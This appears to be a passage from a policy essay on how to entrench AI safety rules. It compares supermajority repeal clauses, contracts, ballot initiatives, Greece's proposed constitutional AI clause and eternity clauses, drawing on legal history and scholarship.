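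Dickinson would rely mostly on existing general law, such as negligence, product liability and fraud. These doctrines use broad standards, such as reasonable care, and leave courts to apply them once the facts are known. For example, if a self-driving car crashes and nobody can find the fault in its software, a court could presume carelessness and make the manufacturer disprove it. He accepts that precise rules have advantages, since most drivers would rather have a posted speed limit than a ban on unreasonable speeds.

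His main example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote to stop hackers from breaking into government computers. A 1996 amendment extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. As computers spread through offices, the ban on exceeding "authorized access" could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase in 2021, in the case of a police officer who searched a license-plate database for private reasons.

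The example supports his warning about technology-specific laws but gives less support to his remedy. The trouble came from a vague phrase, not a precise number that was out of date, and the courts he would rely on took 25 years after the amendment to settle what the phrase meant.

Leaving a rule out also freezes a judgment. If a legislature sets no testing requirement, it relies on lawsuits after harm occurs. That assumes the harm will be small enough for a company to pay for, and that the victims will be alive to sue. These assumptions hold for a car crash but may not for an engineered pandemic. They can also go out of date as AI improves, with no change in the law to alert anyone.

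Kolt and colleagues also argue against waiting, because by the time people properly understand a system's abilities, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which border closures and lockdowns work best early, when governments know least, and become harder to justify once the disease has spread. Dickinson's history of the printing press, the elevator and comic books shows that people often overestimate the dangers of new inventions, but none of those inventions could have done so much harm that people were unable to learn from it.

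Still, a missing rule is usually easier to correct than an entrenched one. A legislature that has no testing law can pass one next year by a simple majority, but it might need two-thirds to change a bad entrenched rule. This advantage shrinks if companies build their businesses around unregulated systems and lobby to keep them that way, and it disappears if a dangerous model has already spread beyond anyone's control. Dickinson's warning about guesses therefore applies more strongly to a locked compute threshold than to an ordinary testing statute, which legislators can revise as they learn.

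## Supermajority requirements for repeal

The simplest way to lock in a testing duty or a compute threshold is to add a clause requiring, say, a three-fifths vote of the legislature to repeal or amend it. Such clauses appeal to legislators mainly because a bare majority can pass them with the rest of the bill. That is also the main reason lawyers object to them and the main reason the clauses seldom work.

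### Counting the blocking minority

In a chamber of 100, 51 members can pass a rule that takes 60 votes to repeal, and 41 members can then keep it. If the rule's supporters lose ten seats at the next election, they are outnumbered 59 to 41, but the rule survives. If it were an ordinary law, its opponents could repeal it after its supporters lost two seats.

The size of the blocking minority depends on the chamber as well as the threshold. The table assumes that the threshold is a share of all members, not only those voting, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against repeal.

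| Chamber | Members | Threshold | Votes to repeal | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House | 435 | Three-fifths | 261 | 175 |
| US Senate | 100 | Three-fifths | 60 | 41 |
| California Assembly | 80 | Two-thirds | 54 | 27 |
| California Senate | 40 | Two-thirds | 27 | 14 |
| New Zealand Parliament | 120 | 60 percent | 72 | 49 |
| New Zealand Parliament | 120 | 75 percent | 90 | 31 |

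In a two-chamber legislature, the rule's defenders need a blocking minority in only one chamber. In California, 14 senators, fewer than an eighth of all the state's legislators, could block the repeal of a rule with a two-thirds clause. In Congress, a three-fifths clause would change less than it seems to, because the Senate already has a sixty-vote rule. The clause would mainly raise the House requirement from 218 votes to 261.

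A supermajority requirement for repeal must also protect itself. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, imagine a law that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. If the requirement covers only the ban, a simple majority can repeal the requirement first and then the ban. Even if the requirement covers itself, a later majority could order the park police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area." Similarly, opponents of an AI testing law could leave the law in place but narrow the definition of a frontier model in another statute. Posner and Vermeule reply that courts already detect this kind of evasion in tax cases and could do the same for entrenched laws.

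### Why American law rejects these clauses

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that an act of Parliament cannot restrict the power of later Parliaments. American judges adopted this principle early, in a case that also established its largest exception.

In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold some 35 million acres of western land to speculators for about a cent and a half an acre. Almost every legislator who voted for the sale had a personal stake in it. Voters removed them, and the next legislature canceled the sale. By then some of the land had passed to new buyers, and their dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that for general legislation "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." But he held that the land grant was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to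 impair, so the later legislature could not cancel the sale.

Later cases followed the same pattern. Posner and Vermeule discuss *Newton*, the county seat case, and *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), in which neighbors tried to stop a fire station in a Washington park that Congress had "perpetually dedicated" to public use. The neighbors lost, though the Court avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly.

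In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court cited Blackstone for the principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors." In the 1980s, regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and some of the acquiring banks collapsed or lost heavily. The Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts but let the new law stand, so Congress kept the power to change its policy.

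### The dispute over the ban

Posner and Vermeule want to discard the ban on legislatures binding their successors. They find no basis for it in the Constitution's text, democratic theory or economics, and they point out that legislatures routinely constrain their successors through loans, contracts, new agencies and irreversible acts. In their view, requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal is another way to do this, and sometimes a better one. For example, a country that wants to convince its enemies that it will stay strong can station troops abroad, which is hard to reverse, or use a two-thirds clause to protect a large military budget. A later majority might prefer the protected budget to the troops, although it would rather have neither.

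Posner and Vermeule also argue that ordinary law strikes only one balance between stability and flexibility, because a statute lasts until Congress repeals it. Congress can already shift that balance toward flexibility by giving a law an expiry date, and they see no reason why it should not be able to shift it toward stability.

John C. Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky published a reply in 2003. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran 2018) places them among the many scholars who accept that every law affects the future but consider binding a later majority different in kind. A government that inherits a large debt has less money, but a majority can still raise taxes, cut spending or renegotiate. Under a valid two-thirds clause, a simple majority can no longer repeal the protected law.

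The standard examples in this literature are a Congress that entrenches its policy on abortion or the death penalty. A similar example for AI is the 2025 budget bill that included a ban on state AI regulation, which passed the House 215 to 214. Under Posner and Vermeule's rule, the sponsors could have added a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal. Safety advocates who want the power to entrench would have to accept that majority having it too.

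Doran thinks both sides are arguing about something that can hardly happen in Congress. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and Congress alone decides whether it has validly passed a bill. If a later Congress repeals an "unrepealable" law by simple majority and treats the repeal as valid, it is valid. Doran distinguishes hard entrenchment, which would prevent repeal, from soft entrenchment, which only makes it harder. In 2011 Congress capped much of its own spending for ten years, with automatic cuts to enforce the caps, but later Congresses loosened them in 2013, 2015 and 2018. He concludes that such a law binds a later Congress only as far as that Congress chooses to treat itself as bound.

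Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, take a position between the two camps. They defend the ban on legislative entrenchment as part of the Constitution's original meaning, and warn that without it a simple majority could in effect pass constitutional amendments. But they think entrenchment can be desirable, and propose a strong presumption that this is true only when it is symmetric, meaning that the same supermajority is required to pass a rule as to repeal it. A bare majority that entrenches a rule may just be protecting its own preferences. Requiring a supermajority to pass the rule should produce better rules, which makes up for the danger of being stuck with them.

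In the earlier model, entrenchment is worthwhile only if wrongful repeal would do enough harm. Requiring a high vote to pass a rule would cut that threshold by more than half if it raised the chance that the rule is right from 50 to 70 percent. But a high vote does not guarantee a good rule. Colorado's weaker 2026 AI law passed by margins large enough that legislators could have locked it in. The requirement also stops some good rules from passing.

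### Binding through contracts and property

The exception in *Fletcher v. Peck* has grown into a common practice. Serkin's *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* describes how American local governments, which cannot pass unrepealable laws, get similar results through private law. For example, a city can sign a decades-long contract with the operator of a public service, sell a conservation easement (a property right that lets its holder stop development on a piece of land), or commit future tax revenue to a project.

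Later officials can break a contract and pay damages, or buy back an easement through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. Courts also limit what a government can give away, under doctrines that protect certain public lands and core powers. Serkin argues that these safeguards used to balance the devices fairly well, but that the balance is shifting, partly because many states have restricted eminent domain to protect homeowners. He would weigh the benefit of letting private parties rely on a promise against the loss of flexibility, and he warns that officials tend to ignore burdens that fall on their successors.

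A state could use the same methods for AI safety. It might sign a ten-year contract with a testing laboratory, so that a legislature would still owe the laboratory money if it stopped the tests. That would give some protection against the quiet budget cuts that a repeal clause does not prevent. A city could sell land for a data center with a covenant against certain uses and give a nonprofit the right to enforce it. Neither method could impose a general duty on every developer, because a government generally cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and safety.

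Serkin's list also includes physical entrenchment, in which a government allows development or destruction that later officials cannot reverse. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is much the same because anyone can then copy them. A legislature can therefore bind every later legislature by a simple majority, without an entrenchment clause, if it permits the release of a dangerous model's weights.

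### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

Congress came closest to a real supermajority clause in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law. The act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a panel of 15 appointed members, to control spending on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending would grow faster than a target, the board would propose cuts. BioCentury's *Senate budget deal repeals IPAB* (2018) explains that these cuts would take effect automatically unless Congress enacted others of the same size. Members of Congress expected to give in to doctors and hospitals, so they arranged for the cuts to happen without congressional action.

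To protect the arrangement, the act barred both chambers from considering bills that would change the central procedure. Under the act's own terms, Congress could abolish the process only through a joint resolution with a prescribed title, which a member had to introduce by February 1, 2017. Three-fifths of all the members of each chamber had to vote for it, and it had to become law by August 15 of that year. A senator introduced a resolution on the last permitted day, but it died in committee, as LegiScan's *US SJR17* records.

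Congress repealed it anyway. On November 2, 2017, the House passed an ordinary repeal bill, the *Protecting Seniors' Access to Medicare Act of 2017* (Congressional Record, 2017), by 307 votes to 111. Senate leaders then put the repeal into a large budget deal, which President Trump signed on February 9, 2018. The ASA (2018), the anesthesiologists' professional society, celebrated the end of a board of "unaccountable appointees." The budget deal had passed the House by 240 votes to 186, which was 21 votes short of three-fifths, but nobody treated the repeal as invalid. The same act also loosened the spending caps that Doran describes, which were another attempt to bind Congress.

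The board was easy to abolish, though. According to AJMC's *Goodbye IPAB* (2018), almost the whole medical world opposed it, and no president ever appointed a member. The actuary had found every year since 2013 that spending would stay under the target, and KFF's *FAQs* reports that the first breach was not expected until 2021. The board therefore had no staff, no record and no beneficiaries to defend it. A supermajority clause protecting a popular program might have lasted longer, but mostly because of the program's supporters.

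Congress could include a three-fifths requirement for repeal in a law creating an AI testing body, but prompt appointments, a budget and a few useful test results would do more to help the body survive.

### Electoral law and public water in New Zealand

New Zealand has a single-chamber Parliament and no supreme written constitution, but it has an entrenchment rule that works. Since 1956, changing a few electoral provisions, including the voting age, the method of voting and the length of a parliamentary term, has required either the votes of 75 percent of all members or a majority in a referendum. Parliament adopted the rule unanimously. The section that sets the 75 percent requirement is not itself entrenched, so any government with a bare majority could repeal it and then change the voting age, though none has tried.

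The rule has blocked a governing majority. In November 2022 the Supreme Court declared that the voting age of 18 was inconsistent with the right to freedom from age discrimination. The Labour government wanted to lower the age to 16 but needed 90 of 120 votes. The opposition National Party's 33 seats were enough to block the change, so the age for parliamentary elections stayed at 18.

In the same weeks, Parliament tried to apply a supermajority requirement to water services. Labour was moving pipes and treatment plants from local councils to four new public entities, and its allies in the Green Party feared that a later government would privatize them. *Water Services Entities Bill* (Sage, 2022), an amendment by the Green member Eugenie Sage, would have required a later Parliament to get the votes of 60 percent of its members, or hold a referendum, to change the section that kept water services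 in public ownership. Labour and the Greens passed the amendment under urgency, a procedure for speeding up bills, and against legal advice, according to the NZ Herald.

Labour, the governing party, and its ally the Greens chose 60 percent because it was the highest threshold they could reach. RNZ (2022) reported that the original idea was 75 percent, but it lacked support in other parties. Parliament's rules require symmetric entrenchment, under which a clause must pass by the same majority needed to repeal it. Labour and the Greens together held just over 60 percent of the seats, so they could satisfy Rappaport and McGinnis's principle with only their own votes.

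Constitutional lawyers objected to the clause in an open letter. By convention, New Zealand entrenches only the core of its electoral law, and water ownership is an ordinary policy question. Chris Hipkins, who ran the government's business in Parliament, called the clause a mistake. The government removed it by amendment on December 6, two weeks after Sage's proposal, and promised to have a committee tighten the rules on entrenchment, as Waatea News' *Three waters entrenchment down the drain* (2022) reported. The bill passed on December 8 with only Labour's votes because the Greens had withdrawn their support over the missing protection, according to RNZ's *Greens pull Three Waters support* (2022).

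The clause would soon have faced a test. Stuff's *Labour stands alone on Three Waters bill* reported that National and the smaller ACT party had promised to repeal the water reforms. They came to power with a third party after the 2023 election, and the new coalition repealed the reforms in February 2024. It had 68 of 123 seats, but changing the section protected by the 60 percent clause would have taken 74 votes. Like the electoral rule, the water clause did not apply to itself, so members could have repealed it by a bare majority if they were willing to cross "a constitutional red line," the NZ Herald noted. A government that crossed that line for water would have found it easier to cross again for the voting age or the length of its own term, which the stronger electoral rule protects.

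### Voter initiatives in California

California's constitution protects laws passed by ballot initiative from the legislature. Citizens can put a proposed law on the statewide ballot by collecting signatures, and a simple majority passes it. The legislature cannot then amend or repeal the law without another popular vote, unless the initiative itself permits it. Voters can repeal the law by a simple majority, so the rule constrains legislators more than it constrains the public.

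Passing a ballot initiative in California is difficult. An initiative needed 546,651 valid signatures to qualify for the November 2026 ballot. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 proposals since 1911. Of these, 19 percent reached the ballot and about a third of those passed, so roughly one in fifteen became law. Sponsors can also withdraw an initiative before the election, which lets them use it as a threat in negotiations with legislators.

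Several AI proposals tried this route in 2025 and 2026. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, filed an initiative on chatbots and children in October 2025, and OpenAI filed a rival one in December. Ballotpedia reports that Common Sense Media's initiative would have let the legislature make changes by simple majority, while OpenAI's would have required two-thirds. In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, State Senator Steve Padilla accused the industry of trying to "freeze" future safety rules.

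The two sponsors merged their efforts in January 2026. Their joint measure, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), kept the two-thirds rule and added that amendments must be "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure." Many initiatives include such wording, and it usually lets legislators strengthen a law but not weaken it. But this measure's stated purposes included encouraging innovation and the state's economic growth as well as protecting children, so a company could have argued in court that a stricter rule was inconsistent with those purposes.

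Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), writing for a group of child safety and technology organizations, objected that the measure "locks in the law, even as the technology races forward." Their letter criticized the measure for defining severe harm as significant physical injury, which left out emotional distress, and for giving the attorney general sole power to enforce the new safety duties. Adding a parent's right to sue over those duties would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. John Bennett told reporters that California could not simply "come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appeared, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In March, EPIC (2026) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative.

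On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, an ordinary bill named after a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must adopt safety plans and alert parents to signs of self-harm. They are also liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harm to users' mental health, which the initiative's definition had left out. OpenAI supported the bill after negotiations that Forlini (2026) describes as tense in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. The legislature can amend the law next year by simple majority.

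In this episode, a leading AI company proposed entrenching the rule, and safety groups opposed the entrenchment because they expected to want stronger rules later. This is awkward for advocates of entrenchment, who tend to imagine safety campaigners writing the entrenched rule and industry trying to remove it.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed initiative, was more flexible. It would have created a state AI safety commission and required it to update its definition of a dangerous system at least once a year, and within 90 days if AI systems showed capabilities well beyond the current definition. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have applied only until the commission set its own. Such an initiative can protect the duty to regulate from legislators while letting officials change the thresholds.

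### Adding a clause to an AI safety statute

In the US Congress, a clause requiring a three-fifths vote to repeal an AI testing law would almost certainly not bind a later majority. A member could still object that a repeal bill was out of order, which would force colleagues to vote openly to set the clause aside, and some might hesitate. The Senate's sixty-vote rule would remain a bigger obstacle to repeal. State legislatures generally cannot bind later majorities either, except where their constitutions allow it.

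British law gives such a clause even less support, since Parliament is supreme and can repeal any law. A few senior judges have suggested that Parliament might be able to bind itself to a special procedure, but no court has enforced such a limit. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 shows how easily a majority can bypass a supermajority requirement. It required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons, 434 votes, to call an early election. On October 28, 2019, Boris Johnson's government got only 299. The next day the Commons passed a one-off bill setting an election date, which needed only a simple majority. Parliament could bypass a two-thirds clause in an AI law the same way.

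In New Zealand, a supermajority clause would work only if later politicians respected it, and they have done so only for electoral law. A compute threshold would resemble the water clause, which one side wanted in order to stop the other from undoing its policy. There would be a stronger case for adding a ban on using AI systems to rig or cancel elections to the provisions that need 75 percent. Its supporters would first need 90 votes, which they could not get without the main opposition party.

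## Constitutional amendment rules and eternity clauses

A supermajority clause in an ordinary statute works only if later legislators choose to respect it. Constitutional clauses bind more firmly, because courts in many democracies refuse to apply statutes that conflict with them. Amending a constitution usually takes a supermajority, several votes or a referendum, and some constitutions contain provisions that no amendment may change. Greece is now trying to add a clause on AI to its constitution.

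### Greece's proposed AI clause

Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced a broad revision of the constitution in February 2026 and set out dozens of changes in May, including a new Article 5B. The English version in The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* begins "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society" and goes on to call for mitigating AI's risks and fully realizing its advantages. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government in parliament, presented the changes as a long-term guardrail.

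The Greek text, which Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) printed with the results of the vote, has no word for "fully." In both languages, the sentence places the duty on artificial intelligence itself and does not mention the state, developers or users, so a court would first have to decide whom it binds.

Greece cannot amend its constitution within a single parliament. Article 110, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*, lets fifty members propose a revision. Parliament then votes twice, at least a month apart, on whether each provision needs revising. After an election, the next parliament decides what the provision will say. In at least one of the two parliaments, three-fifths of the 300 members must vote in favor.

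| Votes in the current parliament | Votes needed in the next one |
|---|---|
| 180 or more in both ballots | 151 |
| 151 to 179 in either ballot | 180 |
| 150 or fewer in either ballot | None, because the proposal fails |

Article 5B got 161 votes in favor and 95 against in the final ballot on September 16, 2026, while 37 members voted "present." The result of the first ballot, in July, was almost identical. None of the government's 33 proposals reached 180 votes, according to Zervou (2026) in *Στην επόμενη αναθεωρητική Βουλή όλες οι προτεινόμενες διατάξεις*. All of them cleared 151, so they go forward, but each will need 180 votes after the election.

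In this procedure, voting "present" means declining to take a position yet. Zervou reports that PASOK, a center-left opposition party, voted "present" on the articles it thinks need revising, while the other opposition parties voted no. The AI clause would have had 198 votes if everyone who voted "present" on it had supported it, so it has a realistic chance. However, the next parliament will have different members, and any 121 of them can block it.

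The next parliament is free to choose the wording, because the current one decided only which provisions to open to revision. It must appoint a new revision committee, agree on a text and pass it by 180 votes in its opening session. Proto Thema's *Step by Step* (2026) describes a dispute over what happens if the election produces no government and parliament dissolves at once. Some constitutional scholars think that such a "one-day Parliament" would use up the only chance and end the revision. The government disagrees, citing a Supreme Court ruling in a criminal case that a one-day parliament did not count as a session.

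Article 110 also forbids a new revision within five years of the last one, which Greece completed in 2019. If the next parliament adopted the AI clause in 2027, nobody could change it before 2032, and changing it would again take two parliaments with an election between them. The wait would probably be longer, since the shortest gap between Greece's four revisions of its 1975 constitution (1986, 2001, 2008 and 2019) was seven years. This is symmetric entrenchment, because the clause would be as hard to remove as it was to adopt.

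### Objections to the Greek clause

A sentence this general is unlikely to be out of date by 2032. It is more likely to have little effect. Konstantinos Komaitis, who works on digital governance at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised this concern in the Greek newspaper To Vima after Mitsotakis announced the revision. He argued that a vague mention of AI would be a symbolic gesture that did little for citizens' rights or the limits of state power.

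Komaitis wanted enforceable duties instead. He did not want technical standards in the text, because "constitutions are not technology roadmaps." He argued that people should be able to challenge AI decisions about their welfare payments, taxes or treatment by the police, that humans should remain legally responsible for those decisions, and that independent bodies should be able to audit the systems. He also wanted the state to work to prevent bias, and humans to keep the final say in life-altering cases.

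Article 5B contains none of these duties. It could still have some legal effect, since Greek courts must refuse to apply statutes that conflict with the constitution. A citizens' group might cite its mention of risks to challenge a weak AI law, and a company might cite its mention of advantages to challenge a strict one. The text would give a judge little help in choosing between them. The ballot measure that OpenAI backed in California had the same weakness, because its purposes included both protecting children and encouraging innovation.

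Mareta (2026), in *Greece is revising its constitution*, objects to the whole revision. She argues that it writes the program of the governing New Democracy party into the constitution, including private universities, a permanent fiscal balance and an end to permanent tenure for civil servants. She also notes that the only votes for it from outside the party came from one member of a small right-wing party and a few independents, some of whom had entered parliament with the far-right Spartans.

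Her objection is weaker against the AI clause itself, since few parties would deny that AI should serve society. But the voting supports her view of the process. Members voted on each article separately, yet support ranged only from 158 to 161, so hardly any supporter seems to have judged the proposals one by one. The 180-vote requirement limits the harm, because New Democracy will need other parties' votes to adopt the clause unless it wins three-fifths of the seats. A party that helped write the clause would also have more reason to defend it later.

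### Measuring how hard a constitution is to amend

Scholars disagree about how to compare countries' amendment rules and how much those rules matter. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Lutz used data from the 50 US states and 32 countries. He estimated the difficulty of each required step, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum, from the experience of the American states, then added these estimates to get a score for each constitution.

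One ranking of how hard constitutions are to amend placed New Zealand's as the easiest, because a simple majority in its single chamber can change most constitutional law, and the United States' as the hardest. Richard Albert's *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (2022) compares this ranking with others. Astrid Lorenz scored 39 constitutions and ranked Belgium's as the hardest to amend, with the United States' tied for second. Arend Lijphart's most difficult group included the United States, Germany and Japan, but Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution.

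Differences like this led Tom Ginsburg and James Melton to doubt that the formal rules matter much. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they argue that "amendment culture", a society's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, predicts constitutional change better. They could not survey those attitudes across two centuries, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. In data on 790 constitutions, the formal rules had no statistically significant effect.

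Ginsburg and Melton estimate a country's amendment culture from how often its previous constitution was amended. Critics question whether this proxy measures culture. The previous constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so by this measure Americans have the least amendment-friendly culture possible. But the Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, so the lack of amendments may reflect that rule more than anyone's attitudes. Countries also often keep their old amendment procedure when they write a new constitution. The same rule can then slow change under both constitutions, and their method would attribute the similarity to culture.

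Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, makes a statistical version of this criticism and offers a simpler index, which adds up the share of votes required in each elected body. Greece needs three-fifths in one parliament and half in another, so it scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Germany needs two-thirds in each of two chambers, but their party makeup is fairly similar, so he instead multiplies two-thirds by a factor for the difference between them and gets about 0.86. The average for 94 democracies is 0.88.

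Tsebelis finds that democracies with more rigid amendment rules amend their constitutions less often, especially when only significant amendments are counted. The effect is moderate, with each standard deviation of added rigidity associated with an amendment rate about a third of a standard deviation lower. He also finds that flexible rules permit amendments but don't cause them, so some countries with such rules amend often and others rarely. He partly attributes Ginsburg and Melton's different result to their inclusion of dictatorships, where leaders may ignore the amendment rules.

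The two findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. In a democracy, a strict rule makes amendment unlikely, but under a lenient rule amendments may be frequent or rare. A drafter therefore cannot judge from the voting threshold alone how long an AI clause would last. The same clause with the same two-thirds requirement might survive for generations in Japan and be amended within a few years in Germany.

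The difficulty of amending a constitution also varies over time within one country. Albert notes that Americans adopted four amendments in less than a decade during the Progressive Era, and that some observers then feared the Constitution had become too easy to change. The voting rules are the same today, but he now considers the document "constructively unamendable," meaning that amendment is legal but politically impossible. He blames deep partisan division, the number of states, and a reverence for the text that makes Americans reluctant to change it. Members of Congress have introduced roughly 12,000 proposed amendments since the founding, and only 27 have been ratified.

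### How long constitutions last

An entrenched clause lasts no longer than the constitution that contains it, unless the next constitution keeps it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that only half of all national constitutions last longer than 19 years, which is also the limit Jefferson proposed on how long one generation may bind another.

If constitutions ended at a constant rate, with half gone after 19 years, about 16 percent would reach 50 years and fewer than 3 percent would reach 100. The actual record is similar. Ginsburg and Melton, in a paper described in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), count only 14 of about 900 national constitutions that had reached 100 years, though some of the others are still in force and may reach that age. An AI safeguard meant to last for centuries should not depend on one constitution.

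These averages include many countries that had coups and civil wars, so they understate how long a constitution is likely to last in a stable democracy. Greece's has lasted 51 years and Germany's 77. But *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that wars and other crises destabilize constitutions, and it treats leaders' ambitions as a principal threat. An emergency involving AI could bring both threats when the safeguard was most needed.

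Flexible constitutions may also last longer. Ginsburg and Melton credit the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution largely to how easy it is to amend. A country that cannot amend a bad provision may eventually discard the whole document, along with any good AI clause in it.

### Prohibition

The United States has entrenched a contested policy in its Constitution and later removed it. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting "intoxicating liquors" from January 1920. Congress proposed it in December 1917, the required three-quarters of the states ratified it in 13 months, and 46 of the 48 eventually did.

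Support for Prohibition then declined. Many people kept drinking, criminal gangs supplied them, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. Senator Morris Sheppard, a sponsor of the amendment, joked in 1930 that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states completed ratification on December 5.

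Constitutional status delayed the end of Prohibition but did not make it permanent. Thirteen of the 48 states could block repeal, so a national majority would not have been enough while that many seemed likely to oppose it. The Depression helped turn opinion so heavily against the ban that this blocking minority disappeared. An AI amendment might be harder to repeal, partly because of today's partisan division and partly because most voters would never notice a limit on model training the way drinkers noticed Prohibition.

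The Eighteenth Amendment banned intoxicating liquors but did not define how much alcohol made a drink intoxicating. Congress set the limit at half a percent in an ordinary statute, the Volstead Act. In the spring of 1933, before the states had ratified repeal, Congress passed another statute allowing beer with 3.2 percent alcohol. Legislators had changed the number without amending the Constitution, which is what critics of frozen thresholds recommend. But this flexibility also let a majority legalize much of what the Volstead Act had banned while the amendment was still in force. If a constitution banned "dangerous" AI systems and left the definition to statute, a later majority could weaken the ban in the same way.

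### Eternity clauses

The best-known eternity clause, or unamendable provision, is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. It prohibits amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 establishes democracy, federalism and the rule of law, and provides that all state authority comes from the people.

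In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The act received the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional change, with the Communist members under arrest or in hiding. The drafters of Germany's Basic Law concluded from this that no majority, however large, should be able to abolish democracy.

Eternity clauses have become common. The constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai found them in about 17 percent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 54 percent of those from 1989 to 2013. The number of constitutions now in force that have one depends on how an eternity clause is defined. *Eternity clause*, an article in a Polish journal, gives 59 out of 193, or 31 percent.

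Eternity clauses also vary in what they protect. Albert lists republican government in France, federalism in Brazil, the national anthem and flag in Turkey, theocracy in Iran and monarchy in Jordan. Article 110 of the Greek constitution protects the parliamentary republic, human dignity, equality before the law, personal liberty and freedom of conscience, among other things. The proposed AI clause would not be on that list, so later parliaments could amend it by the normal procedure.

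Eternity clauses usually depend on courts for enforcement. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates Article 79(3), though it has never done so. India's Supreme Court has struck down several amendments for damaging the constitution's "basic structure," even though the text contains no eternity clause. France's Constitutional Council, however, decided in 2003 that it had no power to review constitutional amendments, so the French clause on republican government depends on politicians to obey it.

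### Getting around an eternity clause

Politicians have got around eternity clauses in three ways. One is to amend the clause itself. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, described recent nationalizations as irreversible and included collective ownership of the main means of production in its list of unamendable principles. By 1989 the two largest parties wanted a market economy and together had the two-thirds majority needed for ordinary amendments. They rewrote the list and the provisions it protected, and the government then began selling the nationalized companies.

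The Portuguese list did not protect itself from amendment. New Zealand's electoral rule and Greece's Article 110 have the same gap. Germany's clause does not mention itself either, but German scholars generally think it must protect itself, since otherwise it would have no purpose. A drafter can close this gap by adding a sentence that makes the clause itself unamendable.

Judges can also set aside an unamendable clause. Honduras's 1982 constitution barred presidents from re-election, made the ban unamendable, and removed from office anyone who proposed to change it. In 2009 the army expelled President Manuel Zelaya after his opponents accused him of seeking to lift the ban. In 2015 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court ruled that the ban was inapplicable because it violated the right to political participation and free speech. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again in 2017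 and won a disputed election, although the legislature had not amended the ban. El Salvador's judges cleared the way for President Nayib Bukele's re-election in a similar way in 2021, and in 2025 his allies in the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

The third way is to replace the whole constitution. Niger's 1999 constitution limited presidents to two terms and made the limit unamendable. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja, near the end of his second term, dissolved the parliament and the Constitutional Court when they resisted him. He then won a referendum on a new constitution with no term limit. Soldiers overthrew him the following February. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt another constitution.

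The Portuguese case should worry an advocate of AI safeguards less than those of Honduras and Niger. In Portugal, the parties that evaded the clause had broad support and a reasonable case that it was outdated, so their method served as democratic correction. In Honduras and Niger, leaders who wanted to keep power needed compliant judges or a dissolved court. A ruler who wanted to use AI systems to stay in office would have the same motive and might use the same methods. An eternity clause would make such a takeover easier for citizens, soldiers and foreign governments to recognize, but it could not stop one by itself.

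### Who decides what an unamendable clause means

Judges who enforce an eternity clause also decide what it means. In 2008 Turkey's parliament passed amendments that would have let women wear headscarves at universities, with 411 of 550 members in favor. The Constitutional Court annulled them because Turkey's constitution makes secularism unamendable. The secularism clause does not mention headscarves, so the judges had to decide what it required. Because the clause was unamendable, even a majority that large had no lawful way to overrule them.

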